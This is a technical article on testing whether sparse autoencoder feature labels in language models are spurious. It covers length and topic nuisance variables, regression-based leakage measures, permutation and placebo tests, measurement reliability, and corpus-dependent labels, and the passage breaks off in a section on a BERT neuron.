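# Testing unsupervised features against known nuisance variables, compared with human inspection

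## Features, labels and nuisance variables

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Much of this work is now unsupervised. Researchers run a large body of text through a language model, record the model's internal activity, and let an algorithm find recurring patterns without telling it what to look for. The algorithm numbers the patterns but doesn't name them. A person, or more often a second language model, then reads the texts on which a pattern is strongest and writes a short description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". People then tend to use the description in place of the pattern, whether they are auditing a model for safety problems or sorting documents.

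A description of a feature can fit every text its author read and still be wrong. Texts that share a topic often also share a length, a format or a stock phrase, and the feature may depend on one of those instead of the topic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activation vectors. The feature's activation on a given input is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present.

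The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes for each feature $i$

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activation: $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

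$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, so minimising the loss leaves most features at zero for any given token. A common alternative, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, removes the activity penalty and instead keeps the K largest activations, setting the rest to zero. The dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

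The training objective does not include any measure of meaning. The sparsity rule is used in the hope that a code with few active parts will line up with concepts, since a whole corpus contains very many concepts but any one passage contains few. This often seems to work, but Peng and colleagues still distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that one can state in words. They call mapping one to the other "a separate challenge".

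The sparsity rule can also make an SAE blend features that merely occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this in a toy model with five known features, where two are active on average and one tends to appear alongside each of the others. An SAE with the right sparsity setting recovered all five. When the setting allowed only 1.8 active features on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training and learned features that mixed in the correlated one. Real text contains many such correlations, and nobody knows the right setting for it in advance.

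### From top examples to a label

The usual way to label a feature starts with finding its top examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used open-source version of this procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE and stored the activations. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed underneath, and asked it to describe concisely what the excerpts had in common. At their prices, labelling a million features cost about 200 dollars. A person labelling features by hand follows the same steps more slowly.

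A worked example in that pipeline's prompt shows how easily a label can include an extra property. Three excerpts contain the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer given is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." That label may be right, but because all three excerpts are positive, we can't tell whether positive sentiment matters to the feature or is incidental.

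The choice of excerpts shown to the labeller measurably affects the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone tended to be specific but failed on weaker activations, while labels written from the whole range of activations could be vague. Many pipelines therefore mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead contrasts ten random excerpts that activate the feature with ten that do not.

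### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

SAE features come with no correct labels to check against, so researchers judge a label by how well it predicts the feature's activations. An automated interpretation score measures this with a language model, the scorer, which receives the label but not the activations. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. In its method, now called simulation, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

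Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced lighter tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few whole passages, then picks those on which the feature should fire. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the highlighting is right. If the label is about American football positions, a passage with "tight end" highlighted should pass, and a passage about line coaches with "about" and "men" highlighted should fail.

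The scores can disagree in informative ways. One feature in the study had a label beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the label named the right kind of token but gave almost no information about the context in which that token had to appear. All three scores agree moderately well with human ratings of the same labels (rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). This is somewhat reassuring, but the raters also worked from short excerpts and could miss anything the excerpts didn't show.

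### What a label commits its author to

To label a feature "careful explanation" is to claim that it is active when the text contains a careful explanation, that it is inactive when the text does not, and that its activation stays the same when other properties of the text change but the explanation remains just as careful.

Templeton and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the claim that a feature is active when its concept is present, and "specificity" for the claim that the concept is present when the feature is active. Reading top examples mainly tests specificity. A reader who finds the Golden Gate Bridge in all twenty of the strongest examples has learned that strong activation rarely occurs without the bridge, but this holds only near the top of the range. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of four features, the strong activations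 all matched the label closely, while the weak ones matched it less well. For the bridge feature, the weak ones tended towards other San Francisco landmarks.

A feature's top examples are all texts on which it fired, so they cannot show its sensitivity, or how often it fires when the concept is present. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by having a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then checking how often the feature fired. Among 1,347 features with automated interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of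 genuine examples. The 6% figure is small but may understate the problem. The study had already discarded about four fifths of the features it sampled, because they fired too rarely or failed on shortened versions of their own examples, and the remaining features were probably the simpler ones.

A label can score highly and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake, and if one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of drawing at least one is about half a per cent, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also took 300 neurons whose labels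 OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or above, and tested them on sentences written to fit the labels and on sentences known to activate the neurons. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and only half of the inputs on which they fired fitted the label.

Random counterexamples are weak in detection tests too. Most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random inactive passage is usually unrelated to the label and easy for the scorer to reject. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder counterexamples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires.

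To test the remaining claim, that nothing else moves the feature, someone has to change one property while holding the concept fixed, or the reverse. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, which ruled out a Python feature. It fired on code that divided by zero but not on typos in English prose, which ruled out a typo feature. The original example could not rule out either label, while "errors in code" fits all of these results. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a benchmark for images, using pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute.

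### A feature that follows length

A nuisance variable is a measurable property, such as length, topic, style or format, that may drive the feature but that the label does not mention. Leakage is how well the nuisance variable predicts the feature's activation, and it can be expressed as the share of the feature's variance that the variable explains. A spurious label fits the examples its author read but names something other than what drives the feature.

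Suppose a chatbot gives 500 long answers and 500 short ones, and 400 of the long answers and 50 of the short ones explain their subject carefully. A feature is active on every long answer and on no short one. About sixteen of its top twenty examples will be careful explanations, so a reader will reasonably label it "careful explanation". A detection test then uses 100 answers on which the feature is active and 100 on which it is inactive. A scorer that recognises careful explanations perfectly will classify 80 of the active answers and 90 of the inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.85. That is a good result, because the median detection score among the real labels that Paulo and colleagues tested was 0.74, and the top quarter began at 0.85.

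Yet the label is spurious, and length predicts the feature perfectly. The 50 short, careful answers and the 100 long, careless ones show this, because the label is wrong for all of them. If all four combinations of care and length were equally common, the label's score would fall to 0.5, which is chance.

Learned text features can encode length. SONAR, a text autoencoder (though not a sparse one), turns each sentence into a vector, and *SPARTA* (2025) reports that one dimension of this vector had a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length across 790 texts. The average absolute correlation for 100 randomly chosen dimensions was 0.20.

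Text length can also affect SAE features purely through arithmetic. A feature has one activation per token, and these must be combined to give a single number for a document. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens, which can rise but never fall as a text gets longer. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) sum the activations, so the total grows with every token on which the feature fires. They found two features that separated the output of particular model families from human writing and were also very sensitive to sentence length, although most of the features that mattered to their classifier were not.

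A labeller working from 32-token excerpts could not notice any of this, because every excerpt is the same length. The labeller would also miss any dependence on position, which no excerpt shows. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, found features in GPT-2 that respond to a token's position in the text rather than to the token itself. The group found them by computing the statistical dependence between activation and position, and they made up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer.

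### Three ways for a label to go wrong

The length example shows one kind of error, in which a feature follows a nuisance variable. The label and the feature agree only because of how the data happen to be distributed, and the agreement can disappear in another dataset. OpenAI similarly warned that its own high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they "are simply describing a correlation".

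A label can also name the right subject but cover too much or too little. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Labels based on top examples tend to be too narrow. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues used top examples to obtain a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or shield, but excerpts from the whole activation range showed that the feature also fired on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. Wider sampling doesn't always help. For a feature about food, it produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored close to chance. An accurate label can also fail to distinguish its feature from others. McCann (2026), in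 *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted 101 different features that expert annotators had all called "plural nouns", some with side notes restricting them to algebra or to scientific writing.

It can be hard to tell a spurious label from an imprecise one. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing faulty labels, has a category called "Missed Context" for labels that leave out a topic, domain or tone common to the examples. Such a label may only need another clause, or it may name the wrong thing altogether. The answer depends on what the feature does when the topic changes, and the existing examples don't show that.

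The last kind of error concerns the model more than the label's wording. A label may describe its feature correctly, with sound boundaries and no nuisance variable at work, and the feature may still reflect nothing the model learned. Text has its own structure, so a feature that fires on one particular word may show only that the word is in the input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs can get similar label scores on networks with random weights and on trained networks.

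## Measuring how much of a feature text length explains

Length predicted the feature perfectly in the invented chatbot data, but it usually predicts real features only partly. A researcher then has to measure how well length alone predicts the activation, and how much the named concept improves that prediction.

### The basic regression

The test uses three numbers per text: the feature's activation $z$, the nuisance variable $x$ (here the number of tokens, or its logarithm) and a rating $c$ of how strongly the text shows the concept in the label. People or a language model can supply the rating, as long as they don't see the activation. The researcher fits a regression of $z$ on $x$ using some of the texts, predicts $z$ for the others, and reports the share of variance that the predictions account for:

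$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

Here $\hat z_i$ is the predicted activation of text $i$, and $\bar z$ is the mean activation in the texts used for fitting. An $R^2$ of 1 means that length predicts activation perfectly, and 0 means that it predicts no better than always guessing the mean. $R^2$ can be negative on held-out texts if the fitted line reflects chance patterns in the fitting texts.

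This $R^2$ measures the feature's leakage from length. Squaring shrinks weak correlations proportionally more than strong ones. The SONAR dimension in *SPARTA* has an $R^2$ of 0.91 with sentence length, while the random dimensions' average correlation with length corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.04.

Next, the researcher adds $c$ to the regression. The incremental $R^2$ of each variable is the joint $R^2$ minus what the other variable explains alone:

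$$\Delta R^2_c = R^2_{xc} - R^2_x, \qquad \Delta R^2_x = R^2_{xc} - R^2_c.$$

The partial correlation expresses the same thing on another scale. It is the correlation between $z$ and $c$ after a straight line in $x$ has predicted what it can of each:

$$r_{zc\cdot x} = \frac{r_{zc} - r_{zx}\,r_{xc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{zx}^2)(1-r_{xc}^2)}}.$$

Take an invented feature labelled "careful explanation". Its activation has a correlation of 0.7 with length and 0.6 with a rating of care, and care has a correlation of 0.6 with length. Alone, care explains 36% of the variance and length explains 49%. Together they explain

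$$\frac{0.7^2 + 0.6^2 - 2(0.7)(0.6)(0.6)}{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.54.$$

Care therefore adds about 5 percentage points to the variance that length explains, and length adds 18 to what care explains. The partial correlation between the feature and care, controlling for length, is $0.18/\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.64}$, or about 0.32. Reporting only the 36% that care explains by itself would make the label look much better supported than it is.

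Either variable could explain the remaining 31 points. Some of them reflect care if careful explanation makes answers longer, but they reflect length if long answers just give the feature more tokens to fire on. The regression produces the same figures in both cases, so 5 points is a cautious estimate of what care contributes and 36% is a generous one. Research on features that predict human preferences often controls for length in this way.

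A feature can be related to length and still deserve its label, so high leakage is a reason to look at the increment but doesn't by itself settle whether the label is right. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human and AI writing on 14 measures of style. Two of these, the variety of words in a text and the entropy of its word frequencies, are known to depend on length, but they stayed among the most important measures when the researchers controlled for it.

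The increment also depends on how the researcher builds the other predictor. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, predicted brain activity in two people looking at photographs, and measured how much a vision model added to a written description of the same picture. In brain regions that respond to places, the vision model added slightly more to a caption of about 10 words than to a narrative of about 41 words (differences of 0.012 and 0.015 in correlation). When the researchers joined four captions to match the narrative's length, the vision model added less to the captions than to the narrative (differences of −0.031 and −0.023). The vision model and the brain data were the same throughout, but length may not be the whole cause of the reversal, because the four captions came from several writers. Similarly, a rating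 of care could leave more for length to explain if it is based on an answer's opening paragraph rather than the whole answer.

For a nuisance variable with categories, such as topic, group means take the place of the fitted line. Eta squared is the share of variance that lies between the groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar z_g - \bar z)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of texts in group $g$ and $\bar z_g$ is their mean activation. Many small groups inflate it. With 500 texts spread over 50 topics that have nothing to do with the feature, the expected value is 49/499, or almost 10%. Computing the group means on some texts and scoring them on others removes the inflation.

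### Curved relations and activations that are mostly zero

A straight line can miss a strong relation between length and a feature. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports that one measure of similarity between Reddit comments was 0.34 when the comments were cut to 10 words, 0.03 at 40 words and 0.32 at 150. A straight line through those points is nearly flat. Using the mean of each length bin, a smooth curve or a decision tree avoids this problem, and held-out $R^2$ shows whether the extra flexibility improves the prediction. If the feature follows a curve in length and the researcher controls only for a straight line, the increment from adding the concept rating can include variation that length explains.

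SAE features raise a further difficulty because they are zero on most tokens. Suppose a feature fires at random on one token in a thousand, regardless of what the text is about. It will fire at least once in about 10% of texts of 100 tokens and in about 63% of texts of 1,000 tokens. Whether the feature appears in a document will therefore correlate with the document's length, even though the feature doesn't encode length.

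Text length affects a method that economists might use on survey answers. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) pools the SAE activations for each answer and marks each feature as present if its pooled value exceeds zero, which gives roughly 10,000 indicators per answer. Carlson then tests which indicators differ between groups. If one group wrote longer answers, many indicators would differ for that reason alone.

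It helps to fit two regressions, one predicting whether the feature fires at all and the other predicting how strongly it fires in the texts where it does. In the random example, length would predict firing but not the average strength of the active tokens. A single $R^2$ would blend the two results and could depend heavily on a few very active texts.

Zeros also make error bars less reliable. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used simulated data to check how often their 95% intervals contained the true value. For one quantity, which compares a regression slope with the model's average local sensitivity, the intervals did so 96 to 97% of the time on bell-shaped data but only 82 to 84% of the time on sparse codes like those of an SAE. Intervals for most of their other quantities were much more reliable.

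### Comparing texts of the same kind

Mixing several kinds of text can make a topic feature look like a length feature, since scientific abstracts and restaurant reviews differ in both topic and length. Guo and colleagues measured how much mixing matters in prompts for eleven tasks, such as naming a capital or adding two numbers. They regressed the model's score for the correct answer on a feature's activation, then split the slope into two parts, one from variation among prompts with the same task, answer and length, and one from differences between such groups. Across four models, the between-group part made up a median of 63 to 82% of the slope. The split doesn't separate the effect of the answer from that of length, but most of the pooled slope came from one or the other. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated everything within groups.

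Kuznetsov and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2025 when they searched for length-sensitive SAE features in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They used only human-written texts, from every domain with more than 1,000 of them. Within each domain, they compared each feature's average value in the longest tenth of the texts with its average in the shortest tenth, and listed the ten features with the largest differences. They then kept only the features on every domain's list, so a feature that follows the topic of one domain is unlikely to remain.

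The procedure finds candidates but doesn't measure leakage. It compares the shortest texts with the longest and ignores the middle 80%. It also ranks features by raw differences, which favours those with large activations. The study's summed activations grow with length even if the firing rate stays constant, and dividing them by the number of tokens would show whether the rate changes too. The paper's text names features 8689 and 14919 in layer 16 as very sensitive to length, but its table lists them under punctuation anomalies and lists 1033 and 16028 under length. The researchers inspected features by hand and found that 1033 reacts to markdown headings, so it may fire more on long texts only because they contain more headings.

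Pooling over tokens can't account for every length effect. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) used activations from single steps of a model's reasoning to compare the SAE features most active in responses of under 1,000 tokens with those most active in responses of over 8,000. The two groups' directions formed separate clusters, faintly in early layers and more clearly in later ones. But long responses probably come from harder problems, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

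### Chance results among thousands of features

A permutation test shows how large an $R^2$ chance alone produces. The researcher shuffles the lengths among the texts, refits the regression, records the $R^2$ and repeats this many times. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles give an $R^2$ at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Passages from the same document should be shuffled as a group, because they resemble each other. To test what the concept adds beyond length, the researcher shuffles the ratings only among texts of similar length, because shuffling them freely would also destroy the relation between care and length.

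The p-value can be small even when text length explains very little of a feature. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is clearly distinguishable from zero, yet it explains only 0.01% of the variance. In a large corpus, almost every feature may have a statistically significant relation to length, so the $R^2$ and its interval are more useful than the test result.

If 10,000 features have nothing to do with length, about 500 of them will still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005, and a permutation test needs about 200,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. Another method needs fewer shuffles. It records the largest $R^2$ among all the features on each shuffle, then accepts only features whose $R^2$ exceeds 95% of those maxima. A thousand shuffles are enough, and the method accounts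 for correlations between features.

Both methods limit the probability of even one false finding, which is stricter than most exploratory work requires. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. For a tolerated share $q$, it sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ whose p-value is at most $iq/m$, and accepts everything up to that rank. Guo and colleagues use it at 5% to pick candidate features. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain ways. Carlson avoids that assumption with a resampling method that limits the probability of $k$ or more false findings, for a $k$ that the researcher chooses. None of these corrections helps with the longer survey answers, because the group differences that those answers cause are real and would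 appear again in a new sample.

Failing to find a relation can also mislead. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) correlated 368 components of a text embedding with relative text length over 4,410 examples. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the paper concludes that it cannot reject the hypothesis that no component follows length. That conclusion seems inconsistent with the spread of the correlations, because with that many independent examples, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.015. Each component may well be too weakly related to length to matter alone, as the paper argues, but hundreds of weakly related components can together predict length well. Regressing length on all the components at once would show whether they do.

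Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a different safeguard, called knockoffs. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without looking at the outcome. Originals and copies then compete in one regression. The score of feature $j$ is the size of its coefficient minus that of its copy, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$. A feature with nothing to contribute is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The procedure takes the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

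$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and accepts the features that score at least $t$.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active SAE features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the procedure accepted 129 features. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations. That is too strong, because a feature can also fail when there are too few data or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee is also approximate, because it requires copies that match the true distribution of the activations. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for activations that are mostly zero.

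More importantly for labels, the test concerned sentiment, and the regression did not include length. If positive reviews tended to be longer, a feature that tracks length could have been accepted as a real sentiment feature. Adding length and a copy of it to the regression would address this. Using length as the outcome would test for leakage, but could miss features that share the same information about length, because each makes the others redundant.

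### A placebo that keeps only length

Liu and Shu's study is the most thorough test of a length artefact in learned text representations. It examines whole embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to texts, but its central test is easy to apply to SAE features.

Many researchers want to know whether online writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT arrived. A common measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of texts, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. An earlier study by Liu applied this measure to 6.06 million comments written between 2019 and 2025 on two political Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Similarity among conservative users had been falling, but after December 2022 it was 0.0081 above its previous trend. Similarity among liberal users changed far less. These results suggested that only conservative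 discourse had become more uniform in the ChatGPT era.

Over the same years, however, the average conservative comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. To test whether length could affect the result, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut them all to the same length, repeating this at different lengths. With DeBERTa-v3, the language model behind the original result, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. The comments, authors and topics were the same at every length, and the rise was eight times the size of the reported break.

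For the placebo, they replaced each comment with a random comment of nearly the same length, drawn from all groups and months. This preserved the mix of lengths in each group's monthly data but removed its original topics, opinions, authors and dates. They then reran the whole analysis on the substitutes, and repeated this procedure fifty times.

The placebo series correlated with the real one at 0.97 for conservative users and 0.82 for liberal users. Two series that both drift over several years can correlate strongly for unrelated reasons, so the effect estimates are better evidence. In the real data, similarity rose 0.0089 more among conservatives than among liberals, relative to their earlier trends. In the placebo data, the average difference was 0.0072, or 81% of the reported one, and 58% of the placebo runs were statistically significant at the 5% level. Similarity had fallen while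 comments were getting shorter, then levelled off when they stopped shrinking. The rise estimated by the statistical model was the gap between this flat line and the earlier downward trend.

The 81% is a share of one estimated effect, not of variance, so it isn't an $R^2$. It also includes the effect of anything correlated with length. If short comments are more often jokes, for example, their substitutes will often be jokes too. To separate length from content, Liu and Shu built artificial months from a single pool of 8,000 long comments, which they cut to match the real lengths. Content could then no longer differ systematically between groups or months, but length still reproduced 78% of the asymmetry. When they measured similarity separately within five length bands and averaged the results, the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant with DeBERTa or either of two other text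 encoders.

They found the same artefact on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where length changed in the opposite direction. On two large technical sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations. The placebo jumped by 1.9 on one site and 2.1 on the other, which accounts for the entire change. They chose their corrected measures after seeing the artefact, and their significance test produces too many false positives. Neither weakness affects the finding that length alone can produce the original result.

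A researcher can run the same placebo test on an SAE feature without running the language model again. Suppose a feature labelled "careful explanation" is more active in one chatbot's answers than in another's. The researcher replaces each answer's activation with that of a random answer of similar length, drawn from both chatbots' answers, and recalculates the difference. If most of the difference remains, length is enough to explain the result, and the label needs other evidence.

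### When the nuisance variable is measured badly

Controlling for a variable removes only the part of it that the researcher has measured. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Across 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, so ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance came from temperature and the rest was error.

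The same calculation applies to a label. In a second invented example, a nuisance variable has a correlation of 0.7 with the feature and 0.6 with the concept, and is the only reason that the feature and the concept are related. Their correlation is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and with a perfect measurement the partial correlation would be zero. A measurement with reliability 0.7 shrinks both of the nuisance variable's correlations by a factor of $\sqrt{0.7}$, to 0.586 and 0.502. The partial correlation becomes

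$$\frac{0.42 - 0.586 \times 0.502}{\sqrt{(1-0.343)(1-0.252)}} \approx 0.18.$$

With 1,000 texts the standard error is about 0.03, so this false signal would look well established. More data make the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 30,000 observations, true correlations of only 0.2 and a fairly good reliability of 0.8, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 25% of the time.

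A computer can count words exactly, but the word count may not be the measure of length that matters. Liu and Shu's DeBERTa embeddings used at most the first 256 tokens of a comment, so comments of 300 and 2,000 words were both cut to the same length. Topic, formality and difficulty are even harder to measure, because their values come from raters or classifiers that make mistakes.

When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values to see where the conclusion changes. In the first invented example, where care had a partial correlation of 0.32 with the feature, dividing out the assumed error in the length measure gives the following:

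| Assumed reliability of the length measure | Partial correlation between feature and care |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |

If the length measure has a reliability of 0.7, length accounts for the whole correlation and leaves no support for the label. Errors in the rating of care have the opposite effect and make the partial correlation too low. If that rating had a reliability of 0.7 and length were exact, the true partial correlation would be 0.43. A researcher who knows neither reliability can't tell whether 0.32 is too high or too low.

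Some confounders have no ready measurement. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) use SAE features as proxies for such confounders. They choose a small set by testing which features remain related to the variables of interest once others are in the model. In standard simulations with yes-or-no confounders, this gave less biased estimates than other ways of representing the text. From a more realistic simulation, they concluded that existing adjustment methods need further investigation.

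Regression also relies on assumptions where data are missing. If every careful answer in the data is long, any estimate of how the feature responds to short, careful answers comes from extending the fitted line. Designers of probe datasets often match texts on length for this reason.

### Artefacts from regressing length out

Researchers sometimes subtract the predicted effect of length from every feature and pass the residuals to another model, instead of adding length to a regression. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love et al., 2023) shows that this can add information about the nuisance variable to features that had none.

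In their most extreme test, the researchers took the answer a classifier was supposed to predict and regressed it out of the features. On data about bank customers, a small decision tree improved from 0.75 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though removing the answer should have made it much worse. The researchers then repeated the test with shuffled features, which held no information about the answer. The tree scored 0.48 before the answer was regressed out and 0.99 afterwards, so regressing it out must have supplied the information.

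One cause of leakage is features that take few distinct values. With two groups, subtracting each group's mean from a yes-or-no feature turns its two values into four, each found in only one group. A decision tree can separate these values even if the differences are tiny. Skewed features can also cause leakage, and the problem grows with the number of features.

SAE activations have both properties. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regression predicts an activation of 0.1 plus 0.002 per token. Two inactive texts, both with an activation of zero, then get residuals of −0.3 at 100 tokens and −1.1 at 500 tokens. The residuals have no overall correlation with length in the texts used for fitting, but the length of every inactive text can be calculated exactly from its residual. A linear regression with length as a control avoids this leakage, and Hamdan and colleagues found none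 in the linear models they tested. The risk arises when someone passes the residuals to a decision tree or a neural network.

This error can raise a classifier's measured performance. When a depression score was regressed out of the speech features used to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, performance rose from 0.71 to 0.91, but it was still 0.84 when the features were shuffled before the subtraction. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* infers leakage from a smaller improvement, but performance can also improve because the subtraction removed noise. Shuffling the features first helps distinguish the two explanations, but not always. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leakage showed up only when the features were shuffled within each group of the nuisance variable, not across all the data.

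A correction can also reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu reanalysed a randomised experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from an AI. The AI-assisted stories were more alike than the others under all three encoders. The researchers then subtracted the average vector and rescaled each remainder to the same length, a common remedy for embeddings that all point in similar directions. After this correction, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others under every encoder. They had started closer to the average, so the subtraction left them with short remainders, and rescaling magnified the noise in them. Measuring each story's distance from the centre of its own group, without rescaling, recovered the original effect.

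## A BERT neuron that meant something different in each dataset

Regression can only control for nuisance variables that someone has thought to measure. The choice of corpus is easy to overlook, because a researcher who takes every top example from one corpus never sees it vary. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the choice of corpus can change a neuron's label. They had set out to find neurons with clear meanings in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

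The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer had a different theme in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported a football club's stadium plans, an air battle in 1940 and a record deal for the band Queen. In a sample of novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who read the top examples from only one dataset could have given the neuron a clear label, such as "questions about song titles" for Quora, but that label would not have suggested the other two themes.

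### Blinded readers and random directions

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They represented each sentence by the vector of 768 numbers, called neurons, that BERT's final layer produces for a special token at the start of the input. For comparison, they also ranked sentences along random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights.

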